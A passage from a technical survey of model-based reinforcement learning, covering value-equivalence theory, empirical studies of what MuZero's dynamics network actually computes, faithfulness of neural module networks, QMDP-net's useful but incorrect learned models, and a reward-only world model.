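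Each pair of a policy and a function adds a condition that the model must meet, so adding pairs can only shrink the set of acceptable models or leave it unchanged. The true model meets every condition.

Adding a policy can rule out a model in the same way. For example, the countdown in the five-square game meets the conditions for the policy that always goes right but not for the one that always goes left.

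If Π contains all policies and V contains all functions, only the true model remains, or no model at all if the network cannot represent the true one. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, much smaller sets are enough. Π can contain just one policy for each action, which always takes that action. V can contain just as many functions as there are states, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each function gives one equation about the probabilities of the next state, and these equations are independent, so together they determine all the probabilities.

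Grimm and colleagues also derived a limit on how much freedom smaller sets leave. If the rewards are known, then with m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities can vary in at most this many independent directions:

|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

|S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions starts with 180 directions. Ten functions bring the limit down to zero with two policies, but only to 100 with a single policy. For example, if that single policy always takes the same action, none of the conditions involve the other action.

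### Models that give every policy its correct value

A planner does not usually need every possible function, since its aim is to find the values of policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore compared the model and the environment after k applications of the operator instead of one. As k grows, the starting function matters less and less, and in the limit only the values of the policies count. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if it belongs to:

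M^∞(Π) = { m̃ : ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π }

Here ṽ_π is the value of policy π in the model m̃, and v_π is its value in the environment. Many models can satisfy this definition even when Π contains every policy, which is not true of the earlier definition. Grimm and colleagues proved that if some feature of the state never affects the values, a model can give that feature any behaviour and still satisfy the definition. In such a model, the lamp in the five-square game could flash at random, stay red for ever or change with every move to the left.

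All the remaining models are still good enough for planning, because the best policy in any model that gives every policy its correct value is also the best policy in the real environment. The model only needs to give correct values for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. But leaving out even one of these can break the guarantee, because it might be the only best policy.

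Games with moves to the left would expose the mistake in the countdown. More data would not expose the mistake in the blue-room model, because that model gives every policy its correct value, so MuZero's loss would stay at zero however varied the games were.

Grimm and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small experiment. They trained models of Four Rooms, a grid world with an element of chance, to give every policy its correct value. When they ran the environment's best policy in one of these models, the player made many diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow. The values can still be correct because chance allows errors in the moves to cancel out on average. For a single policy, an even chance of reaching a square worth 0.8 or a square worth 1 has the same value as a certain move to a square worth 0.9. In their model, the errors cancelled out for all policies at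 once.

### What a low loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues connected this theory to MuZero with an inequality. Under a modest smoothness assumption, and for a simplified version of the loss without the policy term:

(error in the values of policy π)² ≤ C · (average MuZero loss)

Here π is the policy that played the training games, C is a constant, and the left side is the error after the model has run for K steps. A low loss therefore guarantees accurate values for π, but optimal planning is guaranteed only if the values are accurate for every deterministic policy. Even a game with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million.

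MuZero's guarantee is probably stronger than this suggests. Its training data include games by many earlier versions of the program, which played differently. Grimm and colleagues (2020) also counted the policy outputs, and the separate bins into which MuZero divides its value estimates, as extra functions that the model has to get right. They suggested that this variety might explain why MuZero did better than similar systems.

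In the later paper, Grimm and colleagues tested whether more policies would help. They stored past policies with their approximate value functions, and added a loss term that trained the model to predict those values too. Across the 57 Atari games, this gave a small but significant improvement over a version of MuZero trained only on games played by its current policy. The size of the gain fits the theory, but the extra term might also have helped by improving the encoder.

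A search has to evaluate moves that the current policy would not make, and the inequality does not guarantee that the model is accurate for those moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that trained models become less accurate as a policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a similar problem that economists have studied, in which an agent estimates a model from data generated by its own decisions. If no available model is fully correct, the agent can settle on a wrong model and a poor policy. More data will not change either, because the agent never tries the actions that would reveal the error. The countdown persists for the same reason, even though a correct model of its game is available.

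### The case for ignoring the pixels

The main argument for MuZero's design is that a network has limited capacity and should use it for what matters to decisions. In MuZero's 96 × 96 pixel Atari frames, a bullet that covers four pixels takes up less than 0.05% of the picture, but it may decide the game. A loss that counts every pixel equally puts far more weight on a moving background that covers half the screen, even if the background has no effect on the game.

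Schrittwieser and colleagues add that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in large problems. Models that plan in a latent space trained to reconstruct the picture avoid this problem, but still use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. Schrittwieser and colleagues also object to training the encoder, the model and the planner separately, because the encoder and the model then cannot adapt to what planning requires, and the model's errors may build up over several steps.

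Grimm and colleagues supported the argument about capacity in their 2020 paper. They proved that the usual way to train a model, making the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one, because it trades off accuracy across all the transitions, including those that don't matter. They also trained models of limited capacity by this method and for value equivalence on Four Rooms, a game called Catch and a pole-balancing task. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally worked better, especially under the tightest limits.

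These tests were small, and in some the value-equivalent method used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a system like MuZero has to estimate. In others, the functions came only from the set that the system could represent, and the method still had a clear advantage.

Large systems that predict their observations have also performed well, even though this prediction may waste capacity. Rawat describes the Dreamer programs, which train a latent state to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward, then improve a policy inside the resulting model. One version used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and learned from scratch to obtain a diamond in Minecraft.

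Ignoring details can also cause errors if the task changes. Suppose the designers change the rules so that the blue room gives no reward, and retrain only the value output, using pictures of the two rooms. A search that looks one step ahead now gives opening the door a value of 0, because the dynamics network still returns the code for the blue room. The correct value is still 0.9. The dynamics network made the same error about the colour under the old rules, but it didn't affect the value then.

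### When the environment involves chance

MuZero's dynamics network can return only one next latent state for a given latent state and move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left environments with chance events to future work. Others have since proposed architectures that allow for several outcomes. But *λ-models* (2023) showed that when transitions involve chance, MuZero's loss does not recover the correct value function, even if the model is correct.

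Suppose the door now leads to the red room or the blue room with equal probability, and the red room gives a reward of 1 and the blue room gives 0. A correct model also samples one of the two rooms at random, independently of what happens in the real game. Half the time the sampled room differs from the real one and the squared error in the predicted value is 1, so the average loss is 0.5. A model that always returns a nonexistent room with a value of 0.5 has a lower loss, because its squared error is 0.25 every time.

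In general, if z is the target from the real game and v is the value of the state that the model draws independently:

E[(z − v)²] = (E[z] − E[v])² + Var(z) + Var(v)

The first term on the right is the error in the average value, which matters for planning. Var(z) is the spread of the real outcomes, which the model cannot change. Var(v) is the spread of the values the model predicts, and the loss penalises this spread even though a correct model must have it.

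Training can also make the value function wrong. Suppose the designers freeze the correct model and train only the values. When the model samples the red room, the real room is blue half the time, which lowers the red room's learned value. Real visits to the red room raise it towards 1. If each game supplies one training position in front of the door and one inside the room, the loss is lowest when the red room has a value of 0.75 and the blue room 0.25, instead of the correct values of 1 and 0.

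*λ-models* reports that when the model and the value function train together, neither converges to the correct solution, although the loss may still work well in some stochastic environments. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to a family of losses that train models to predict values. It showed that these losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and it proposed corrections.

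They also found that a deterministic model can be enough to predict accurate values, though learning a calibrated stochastic model still has advantages. With the imaginary room, for example, a deterministic model correctly values the state in front of the door at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Correcting the loss for chance would not help with the original red and blue rooms, however, because no loss that compares only rewards, values and policies can distinguish them.

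## What MuZero's dynamics network turns out to compute

Very different models can reach the same loss, so researchers have trained their own versions of MuZero and examined the dynamics networks to see what training produces.

### Two routes through MountainCar

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) compared encoded and unrolled latent states directly on MountainCar, a small control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The full state is the car's position and velocity. The latent state in their main example had four numbers, and they plotted it in three dimensions by keeping only the three directions in which it varied most.

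De Vries and colleagues took the observations and actions from a successful run and traced two paths through the latent space. For one path, they encoded every observation. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and then unrolled the dynamics network with the same actions. The paths would coincide if the network passed the two-route test for a world model, but they separated, and the unrolled states occupied a completely different region from the encoded ones. Repeated experiments gave the same result. The researchers point out that no term in the loss keeps the two paths together.

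So the network fails the test, but the unrolled states may still be useful. The system could have two codes for each situation, one for encoded states and one for unrolled states, and the prediction network could learn to use both. In a second experiment, the agents received real observations only at intervals and relied on unrolled states in between. All of them kept solving the task with gaps of up to 10 steps, although training had unrolled the network for only three. The unrolled states therefore contained enough information to choose good actions. However, this test used a single run of each version, and choosing when to push left or right may require much less information than specifying the car's exact position and velocity.

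The encoded states looked more like a map of the task. A grid of positions and velocities appeared in the latent space as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. Some states that are neighbours on the grid but many moves apart were far apart on the sheet. The researchers concluded that MuZero had recovered essential parts of the dynamics from rewards alone. But MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are a few moves apart also have similar values, as the paper notes. A latent space that arranged states only by value might look similar.

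### Errors in the predicted rewards

He and colleagues tested whether the network meets the more lenient standard of value equivalence. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several stages of training. They chose environments without chance or hidden information, which is the setting MuZero was designed for.

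For a given state and a sequence of h actions, they defined the model's error as:

error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |

The sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, where r is the real reward and r̂ is the reward that the dynamics network predicts as it unrolls. The measure leaves out the value network, so any error comes from the encoder or the dynamics network. To evaluate a whole policy, the researchers averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce, then took the absolute value of that average.

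The first test evaluated the learned models on MuZero's own policy, which should be the easiest case. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same as the number of steps unrolled in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated their training data, over horizons that training had covered.

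In all three environments, the model's error tended to be larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. At each sampled state, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. Cart Pole has two actions, so each state had 2⁸ = 256 sequences. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable. The countdown in the five-square game, which was wrong about every move to the left, is an extreme case.

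Many of the unlikely sequences are also bad, so errors on them might not matter for planning. He and colleagues therefore tested the models on policies that would matter. They used the model from one stage of an agent's training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which played better.

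This limits what planning can achieve. If the model gives a better policy the wrong value, a deeper search won't reveal that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn much the same reward over only five steps. When the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three environments, the errors became much larger, but the overall pattern remained.

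### Search without the learned policy

MuZero's search normally relies on the predicted policy and values as well as the dynamics network. To isolate the dynamics network, He and colleagues replaced the predicted values with the rewards from random play inside the model. They then ran the search with and without guidance from the learned policy, and repeated both versions with the real environment in place of the model.

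| Environment | Guided search in the learned model | Unguided search in the learned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | Beat the learned policy alone, given enough simulations | Worked to some extent, but much worse than in the real environment |
| Lunar Lander | Beat the learned policy alone, given enough simulations | Failed completely |
| Breakout | Did not beat the learned policy alone | Failed completely |

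Even where guided search helped, it helped much less than the same search using the real environment instead of the learned model, so the model's errors were limiting the benefit of planning.

Guidance from the learned policy speeds up any search by saving simulations that would otherwise go to poor moves. With the real environment, the disadvantage of searching without this guidance shrank quickly as the number of simulations rose, but with the learned model it persisted. He et al. suggested that the learned policy also keeps the search among moves for which the model is accurate. They tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that the unguided search strayed further from the moves the policy favoured, and that the model made larger errors on the sequences this search simulated.

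These tests are harder than MuZero's normal use of its model. Random play soon departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and simulations in Lunar Lander could run for 128 steps although training had unrolled the model for only 10. A network could fail here and still support short, guided searches. The Breakout result is also harder to interpret, because removing the guidance reduced performance no more with the learned model than with the real game. Unguided search may simply be a poor way to play Breakout. Still, a dynamics network that correctly predicted how the environment changes would have matched the real environment even in all these searches.

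Components other than the dynamics network can also cause a search to fail. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries all the moves at one depth before going deeper and ignores the learned policy. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when they also replaced the dynamics network with the real simulator.

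In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the player has five possible moves. Five simulations are enough to try each move once and choose the one with the highest predicted value, but this did much worse than following the learned policy without search. Since the simulator made no mistakes, Hamrick et al. traced the problem to the value network, which seems unreliable after moves that the learned policy considers unlikely. The version of the search in He et al. avoids this problem because it doesn't use the value network.

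### What planning adds after training

MuZero can play well with a flawed model partly because, in most tasks, it hardly needs the model after training. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks, then tested a version that had trained with search but played without it, choosing moves from the learned policy alone. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero, which also searches during play.

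| Task | Score without search during play |
| --- | --- |
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | 96.8 |
| Cheetah (a running robot) | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (a standing robot) | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 32.6 |

The median is 90.3. Only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search during play. In Go, MuZero's win rate against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, fell from 72% to 40% without search.

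Search mattered more during training, when it set the targets for the learned policy and chose the moves. A version that searched only one step ahead reached a median score of 46.7. Deeper search raised the median to 68.5 when used only to set the targets, to 66.7 when used only to choose the moves, and to 90.3 when used for both.

In most of these tasks, then, the dynamics network's main effect is to help train the policy network. That doesn't require much accuracy many steps ahead. Even in Sokoban and Go, Hamrick and colleagues got reasonable results when the search during training looked only two steps ahead. He and colleagues found that the models' errors were small when predicting a short way ahead on play close to the agent's own.

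The small benefit from search during play doesn't by itself show that the model is bad, because even a perfect model adds little when the policy already chooses good moves. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the real simulator, searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points over normal play. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where 625 simulations in the simulator more than doubled the score. But the simulator also gave the search information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

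With the learned model, by contrast, 625 simulations left scores a median of 4.7 points below normal play. That comparison did not include Go.

An accurate model should be most useful in situations that were not in the policy's training. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then giving them new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. Even so, those agents did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

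The benefit of search also varies between experiments. In all three of He and colleagues' environments, full MuZero played substantially better than its learned policy alone throughout training, although some of that gain may have come from the value network.

The best evidence that MuZero's model is accurate comes from full-size Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the fully trained MuZero up to 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times longer than in training, and it played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. The two systems were trained separately, so a better policy or value network could have hidden some errors in MuZero's model. But a badly wrong model would probably have weakened its play in searches that long. Across the Atari games, longer searches improved scores only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations.

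### A richer representation of policy and value

Jinke He and colleagues concluded that MuZero's success cannot depend mainly on finding better policies by planning, because its model is too limited. They conjectured that the model instead gives MuZero a more powerful way to represent values and policies.

A standard method such as deep Q-learning passes the picture through a network once and reads off a value for each action. MuZero applies its dynamics network repeatedly, evaluates the results and combines them. The whole process is still a function from pictures to values and moves, but it uses far more computation. It could be a better function even if its latent states matched no future situation in the game. Other researchers have used this principle to build networks that have the structure of a planner but are trained only on the final output. Some do well on puzzles that seem to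 need planning.

Schrittwieser and colleagues report a result that fits the conjecture. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero despite using a smaller network for each position in the search, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. They suggested that MuZero may store intermediate computation in the search tree, so that each use of the dynamics network adds to its analysis of the position. A simulator that only returns the next board could not add to the analysis in this way.

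He and colleagues did not test their conjecture, and Hamrick and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that search provides better training targets and better training games. Schrittwieser and colleagues had reached a similar view after training the same network on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning instead. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, which they attributed to a weaker learning signal. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires the dynamics network to simulate the game accurately for long.

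The conjecture can't be a complete explanation, however. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, guided search beat the learned policy even though it took all its estimates from rewards the model predicted. To that extent, the model helped the agent plan in the ordinary sense, by predicting the consequences of actions.

### Decoded boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised 2025), Guei, Ju and colleagues used a decoder to find out what MuZero's model gets wrong about the game itself, because errors in predicted rewards don't show this. They trained one MuZero for each of five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

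Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system, so its loss also shaped the encoder and the dynamics network. For the Atari games, they added a second loss that pulled the dynamics network's latent states towards the encoder's. These losses gave the networks local targets that plain MuZero lacks, which may make them easier to interpret. In tests on Breakout, most of the decoded screens were wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less. They were much better at 25, the weight chosen for the Atari games. The heavier weight may have changed the latent states, or it may just have trained a better decoder.

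"Demystifying MuZero Planning" decoded MuZero's latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps and compared the results with the real game. In Go and Gomoku, the stones were mostly in the right places after a few steps, but the boards were blurred by step 20. In the Atari games, errors were more common and increased with the number of steps. They were worst for small and moving objects, such as the paddle in Breakout, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong.

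Some of these mistakes came from the decoder rather than the dynamics network. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even at step 0, before any unrolling. Yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done if its latent state held no information about the ball. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. An object missing from a decoded picture may therefore still be present in the latent state.

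Guei and colleagues also unrolled the network from the first move of a game to the last. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions followed the real game well, with several mistakes. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones when they unrolled the network only five steps at a time, as in training, but not when they unrolled it from the start of the game.

The researchers attribute this difference to the visual simplicity of board games. The rules may matter too. In Gomoku, each move adds one stone and changes nothing else, so a network can follow the game by adding the stones it receives as actions. In Ms. Pacman, the player's actions don't determine where the ghosts go.

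In all five games, the errors were also generally larger on play from early in training, which contained positions that the final agent no longer reached.

### Impossible positions in the search tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree, which can include illegal moves and continue after the game has ended. Positions that could occur in a real game produced clear boards. The boards became blurred when a simulation placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won.

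In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The predicted value still correctly favoured Black. To test this more widely, the researchers unrolled the network to the end of 500 games and then for another 100 steps. The predicted values remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end.

After a game ends, the network preserves the result, which the search uses, probably because MuZero's training teaches it to keep predicting the same value. Training unrolled the network for only five steps, but the network learned this rule well enough to apply it for about twice as many. No correct next board exists once the game is over, so the blurred boards are not really errors about Gomoku.

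This matters more near the end of a game and in large search trees, because the search then runs out of legal moves to explore and extends more branches past the end.

### When errors cancel and when they build up

Some errors may cancel, because MuZero's search averages the results of many simulations. If μ is the move's true value and δᵢ is the error in simulation i, the average of n simulations is:

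μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

For example, suppose a move has a true value of 0.5 and four simulations return 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Each is wrong, but the errors cancel and the average is exactly right. If all four had returned 0.7, averaging would not have helped.

Guei and colleagues looked for this effect by averaging the predicted values over 1, 15 or 30 successive unrolled steps. They compared each average with the average of the values the network predicted when it encoded the real positions. In Go, single predictions became worse with more unrolling, but the longer averages had much smaller errors, which suggests overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with errors levelling off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors consistently had the same sign, though they stayed within a limited range.

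The researchers also argued theoretically that search can still find the best move in the long run if the average error shrinks to zero. The argument is sound, but its premise comes from these measurements, which followed games that the agent played. A search tree also contains moves that the agent would avoid, for which He and colleagues found larger errors, and those errors may not cancel. The comparison would also miss any mistake that the network makes about both encoded and unrolled positions.

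Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move to test whether extra simulations could do harm, which would show that errors do not always cancel. More simulations strengthened play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already achieved the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the number reached the thousands. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors in the unrolled values built up until they misled the search. This explanation fits He and colleagues' results, since a larger tree includes longer sequences and more moves that the agent would rarely make.

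MuZero's dynamics network is therefore inaccurate even by the standard of value equivalence. It is most reliable for a few steps ahead, along lines the agent would probably play. In board games it is also partly a world model, because its latent states track the position through long sequences of moves. But the evidence for this in plain MuZero is indirect, because Guei and colleagues decoded boards from networks they had trained to make the boards readable.

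## Other networks whose modules do not do what their names say

Researchers have found similar mismatches in networks very different from MuZero. These networks answer questions about pictures and texts, steer simulated robots, play small games with most observations hidden, or solve puzzles. Only the game-playing networks learned from reward. The others learned mainly from correct answers or an expert's moves, but in all of them the training signal applied only to the system's output.

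### Modules that find and filter

A neural module network answers a question by assembling a small program out of modules with named jobs. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, for example, the program is:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should pick out every dog, and filter should keep only the black ones. If the two counts are equal, the sentence is true. The program explains the answer only if each module performs its intended function.

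*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules do what their names say. Its image network judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images. An object detector proposed 36 boxes in each image, and modules such as find gave every box a probability of belonging to their output. The basic version trained on a supervised loss that compared only its final true-or-false answer with the correct one. It also received a ready-made program for each sentence, so it did not have to work out which modules to use.

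The researchers call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. To measure this, experts drew the correct boxes for every module in 536 examples. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5, and the selection is correct if the box overlaps one of the experts' boxes closely enough. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The score combines them:

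F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a picture contains four dogs and the `find` module selects two boxes, only one of which contains a dog, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector failed to propose boxes for some objects.

The basic network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, but its average F1 was only 0.11. A similar network without modules answered 71.7% correctly. In one picture, the find module missed one of the dogs because it was also doing the filtering step, yet the final answer was right. In another, the final count of three was correct even though the find module had given most boxes meaningless probabilities.

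Much of the trouble came from the count module. It received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could recognise objects by itself, and training did little to correct the find module. Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler versions. One just added up the probabilities, so its total depended entirely on the earlier modules. This version can count objects that aren't there, since 20 boxes that each have a 5% probability of containing a dog add up to one dog. The other version used fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and improbable boxes.

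Information also leaked through the word encodings. A modern language encoder represents each word in its context, so the code for "car" in "red car" may include the colour. The find module can then look for red cars, which makes the filter module redundant. To prevent this, the researchers blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use. They also tried pretraining find and filter on correct boxes from another dataset, which gave these modules a training target for their own outputs.

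| Version | Correct answers | F1, all modules | F1, find | F1, relocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count module with visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Count module that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Count module that discounts overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| The same, with other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| The same, with pretraining instead | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
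| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The best version was about four times as faithful as the basic one, but its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower. It still reached only about half the possible faithfulness score, and the relocate module, which should move from one object to a related one, did not improve. The objects that relocate has to find are small, such as a dog's tongue, and the experts found them hard to mark.

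The scores also depend on the scoring rules. When the researchers stopped penalising modules for boxes that overlapped a correct one only slightly, the basic network's score rose to 0.25 and the best network's to 0.62. But the basic network scored lowest and the best network highest under all four sets of rules they tried.

A low score can show that a module's name is wrong, but it doesn't identify the module's causal role, because the measure only compares the module with its named job. Suppose that find gave every dog a probability of 0.4 and everything else 0. It would score zero, but a flexible count module could still learn to decode its output perfectly.

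### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answered questions about passages of text. Here find spreads its probability over the words of the passage, and the score for each module is:

I = −Σᵢ log(probability on the i-th correct phrase)

Lower scores are better. When only one phrase is correct, a module that assigns it half the probability scores 0.69, and one that assigns it a tenth scores 2.30. The researchers had correct outputs for 215 questions.

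The network scored 11.2 (lower is better) when it was trained on answers and, for some questions, on the correct program. Adding targets for the modules that look up numbers and dates improved the score to 6.5. The find module's score improved from 13.7 to 7.6, although it had no such targets. The F1 score for the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

In a version without correct programs, the network could use a module called extract-answer, which skips all the steps and takes an answer directly from the passage. Whenever the network used this module, the others got no training. Removing extract-answer improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced performance from 63.5 to 60.8.

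Subramanian and colleagues also argue that leaving out a module makes the other modules take over its function. Without a module that picks the largest number, for example, the find module has to locate the longest touchdown by itself. The argument is plausible, but their figures don't clearly support it. The network without such modules scored 8.4, which is worse than the 6.5 with extra targets but better than the 11.2 without those targets.

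The text network generalised better to new kinds of question when its modules were more faithful, but among the picture networks, the least faithful one tended to generalise best. When the text network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, the extra module targets raised its performance from 32.3 to 78.3.

Another way to test modules is to rearrange them. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes how Bahdanau and colleagues took networks trained on questions about simple shapes and asked them questions that combined familiar steps in new ways. Tensor-NMN failed even when it received the correct programs, although modules that did their named jobs should have worked in the new order. A second network, Vector-NMN, was nearly perfect on all but one family of questions, so training on final answers can still produce reusable modules. Berlot-Attwell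 notes that the two networks differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why one succeeded. Liu and colleagues found that the modules of a modified Tensor-NMN mostly did their jobs, except for one that had become a preprocessing step.

### A wrong model that helps a planner

In a modular network, a flexible module can learn to perform the function meant for a neighbouring module. QMDP-net's planner follows a fixed algorithm, so training has to adapt the learned model to the planner.

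Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, designed this network for robots that have a map but cannot observe their own location. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the robot might be in. A filter module updates the belief after every action and observation. A planner module then calculates Q(s, a), the value of each action in each state, and averages over the belief:

q(a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

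The network learns the transitions, observations and rewards that these modules use. The planning algorithm, QMDP, is fast because it calculates Q as if the robot will know its exact state from the next step on. As a result, it assigns no value to actions that would only help the robot learn its state.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two places that look the same. In the first, the goal is on the left and a wall is on the right. In the second, they are the other way round. The robot earns 10 points for going straight to the goal. It loses 1 point for each wasted turn and another 5 for hitting the wall.

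| Action | Value in the first place | Value in the second place | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Stay | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The planner rates staying highest because it assumes the robot will know where to go on the next turn. But staying gives the robot no new information, so it repeats the same calculation and never moves. If the model wrongly subtracts 3 points from the reward for staying, the value of staying falls to 6, so the robot moves and either reaches the goal or learns where it is by hitting the wall.

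Karkus and colleagues claim that QMDP-net can learn an "incorrect" but useful model of this kind. They first showed that such models exist by changing the rewards by hand in simulated 29 × 29 mazes. With the correct model, QMDP reached the goal in 63.2% of trials. Multiplying the penalty for staying in place by 20 raised this only to 65.0%. Multiplying the penalty for staying by 50 and the penalty for turning right by 10, which also broke the symmetry between left and right, raised the success rate to 93.0%. The average total reward, calculated with the correct rewards, rose from 1.09 to 4.96. Although the test covered only one kind of maze, it shows that an incorrect model can lead to better plans when the planner is approximate.

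The evidence that QMDP-net learns to do this by itself is less direct. It was trained without rewards, on a supervised loss that compared its actions with an expert's. The expert was the QMDP algorithm with the correct model, and the researchers kept only the runs in which the expert reached the goal.

| Task | QMDP with the correct model | QMDP-net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 × 18 grid with random errors | 98.1% | 98.8% |
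| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2% | 98.0% |
| 19 × 19 maze with random errors | 63.1% | 93.9% |
| Hallway2, a maze designed to expose QMDP's weakness | 37.3% | 82.9% |

Both columns use the same planning algorithm, so the improvement must come from what the network learned. End-to-end training adapted the model to the planner, but it needed examples of success to learn better plans. When the training data included the expert's failures, QMDP-net did no better than QMDP.

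The researchers also plotted the learned model for the 18 × 18 grid. The filter's beliefs were reasonable, and the reward function gave obstacles negative values and the goal a positive one. But the filter and the planner had learned different transitions for the same robot, and the planner's did not match the robot's real actions. Part of this mismatch may be harmless relabelling, because the planner's "action 1" need not mean the robot's first action. The plots also come from a task in which QMDP-net had almost no advantage over QMDP, so they can't show which errors helped in the mazes.

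Extra planning sometimes lowered QMDP-net's success rate, which is another sign that its learned model was wrong. The researchers trained the network on small grids with 90 rounds of value calculation and tested it on the floor plans of real buildings. In a building at MIT, it succeeded in 86.2% of trials with 90 rounds, 96.0% with 180 and 91.4% with 450. With a correct model, more rounds would make the planner's values more accurate. Karkus and colleagues suggest that the learned model had adapted to the number of rounds used in training. In another building, however, the success rate kept rising up to 450 rounds.

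### A model trained only on reward

QMDP-net's planner uses its learned functions where a model belongs. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) used an architecture that did less to make a module act as a model. They called the module a world model, but trained it only to increase the system's reward.

At each time step, the agent received a real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received the module's output, computed from the previous observation (real or not) and the last action. The policy could not tell which it was getting. The researchers trained the policy and the module together with a version of REINFORCE. No loss compared the module's output with the observation it replaced.

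They had reason to think a proper model might be unnecessary. For the simple task of keeping a pole upright on a cart, they chose random numbers for the equations that describe the pole, found a controller that worked for those equations, and applied it to the real pole. This often succeeded, even though the equations gave no useful predictions.

Swinging the pole up from below is harder, but the agents could still do it when they saw only 10% of the real observations, and about half the time when they saw 5%. To find out what the module had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real task. Some swung the real pole up and balanced it for a while before it fell. In one module's version of the task, the pole came to rest at an angle instead of upright.

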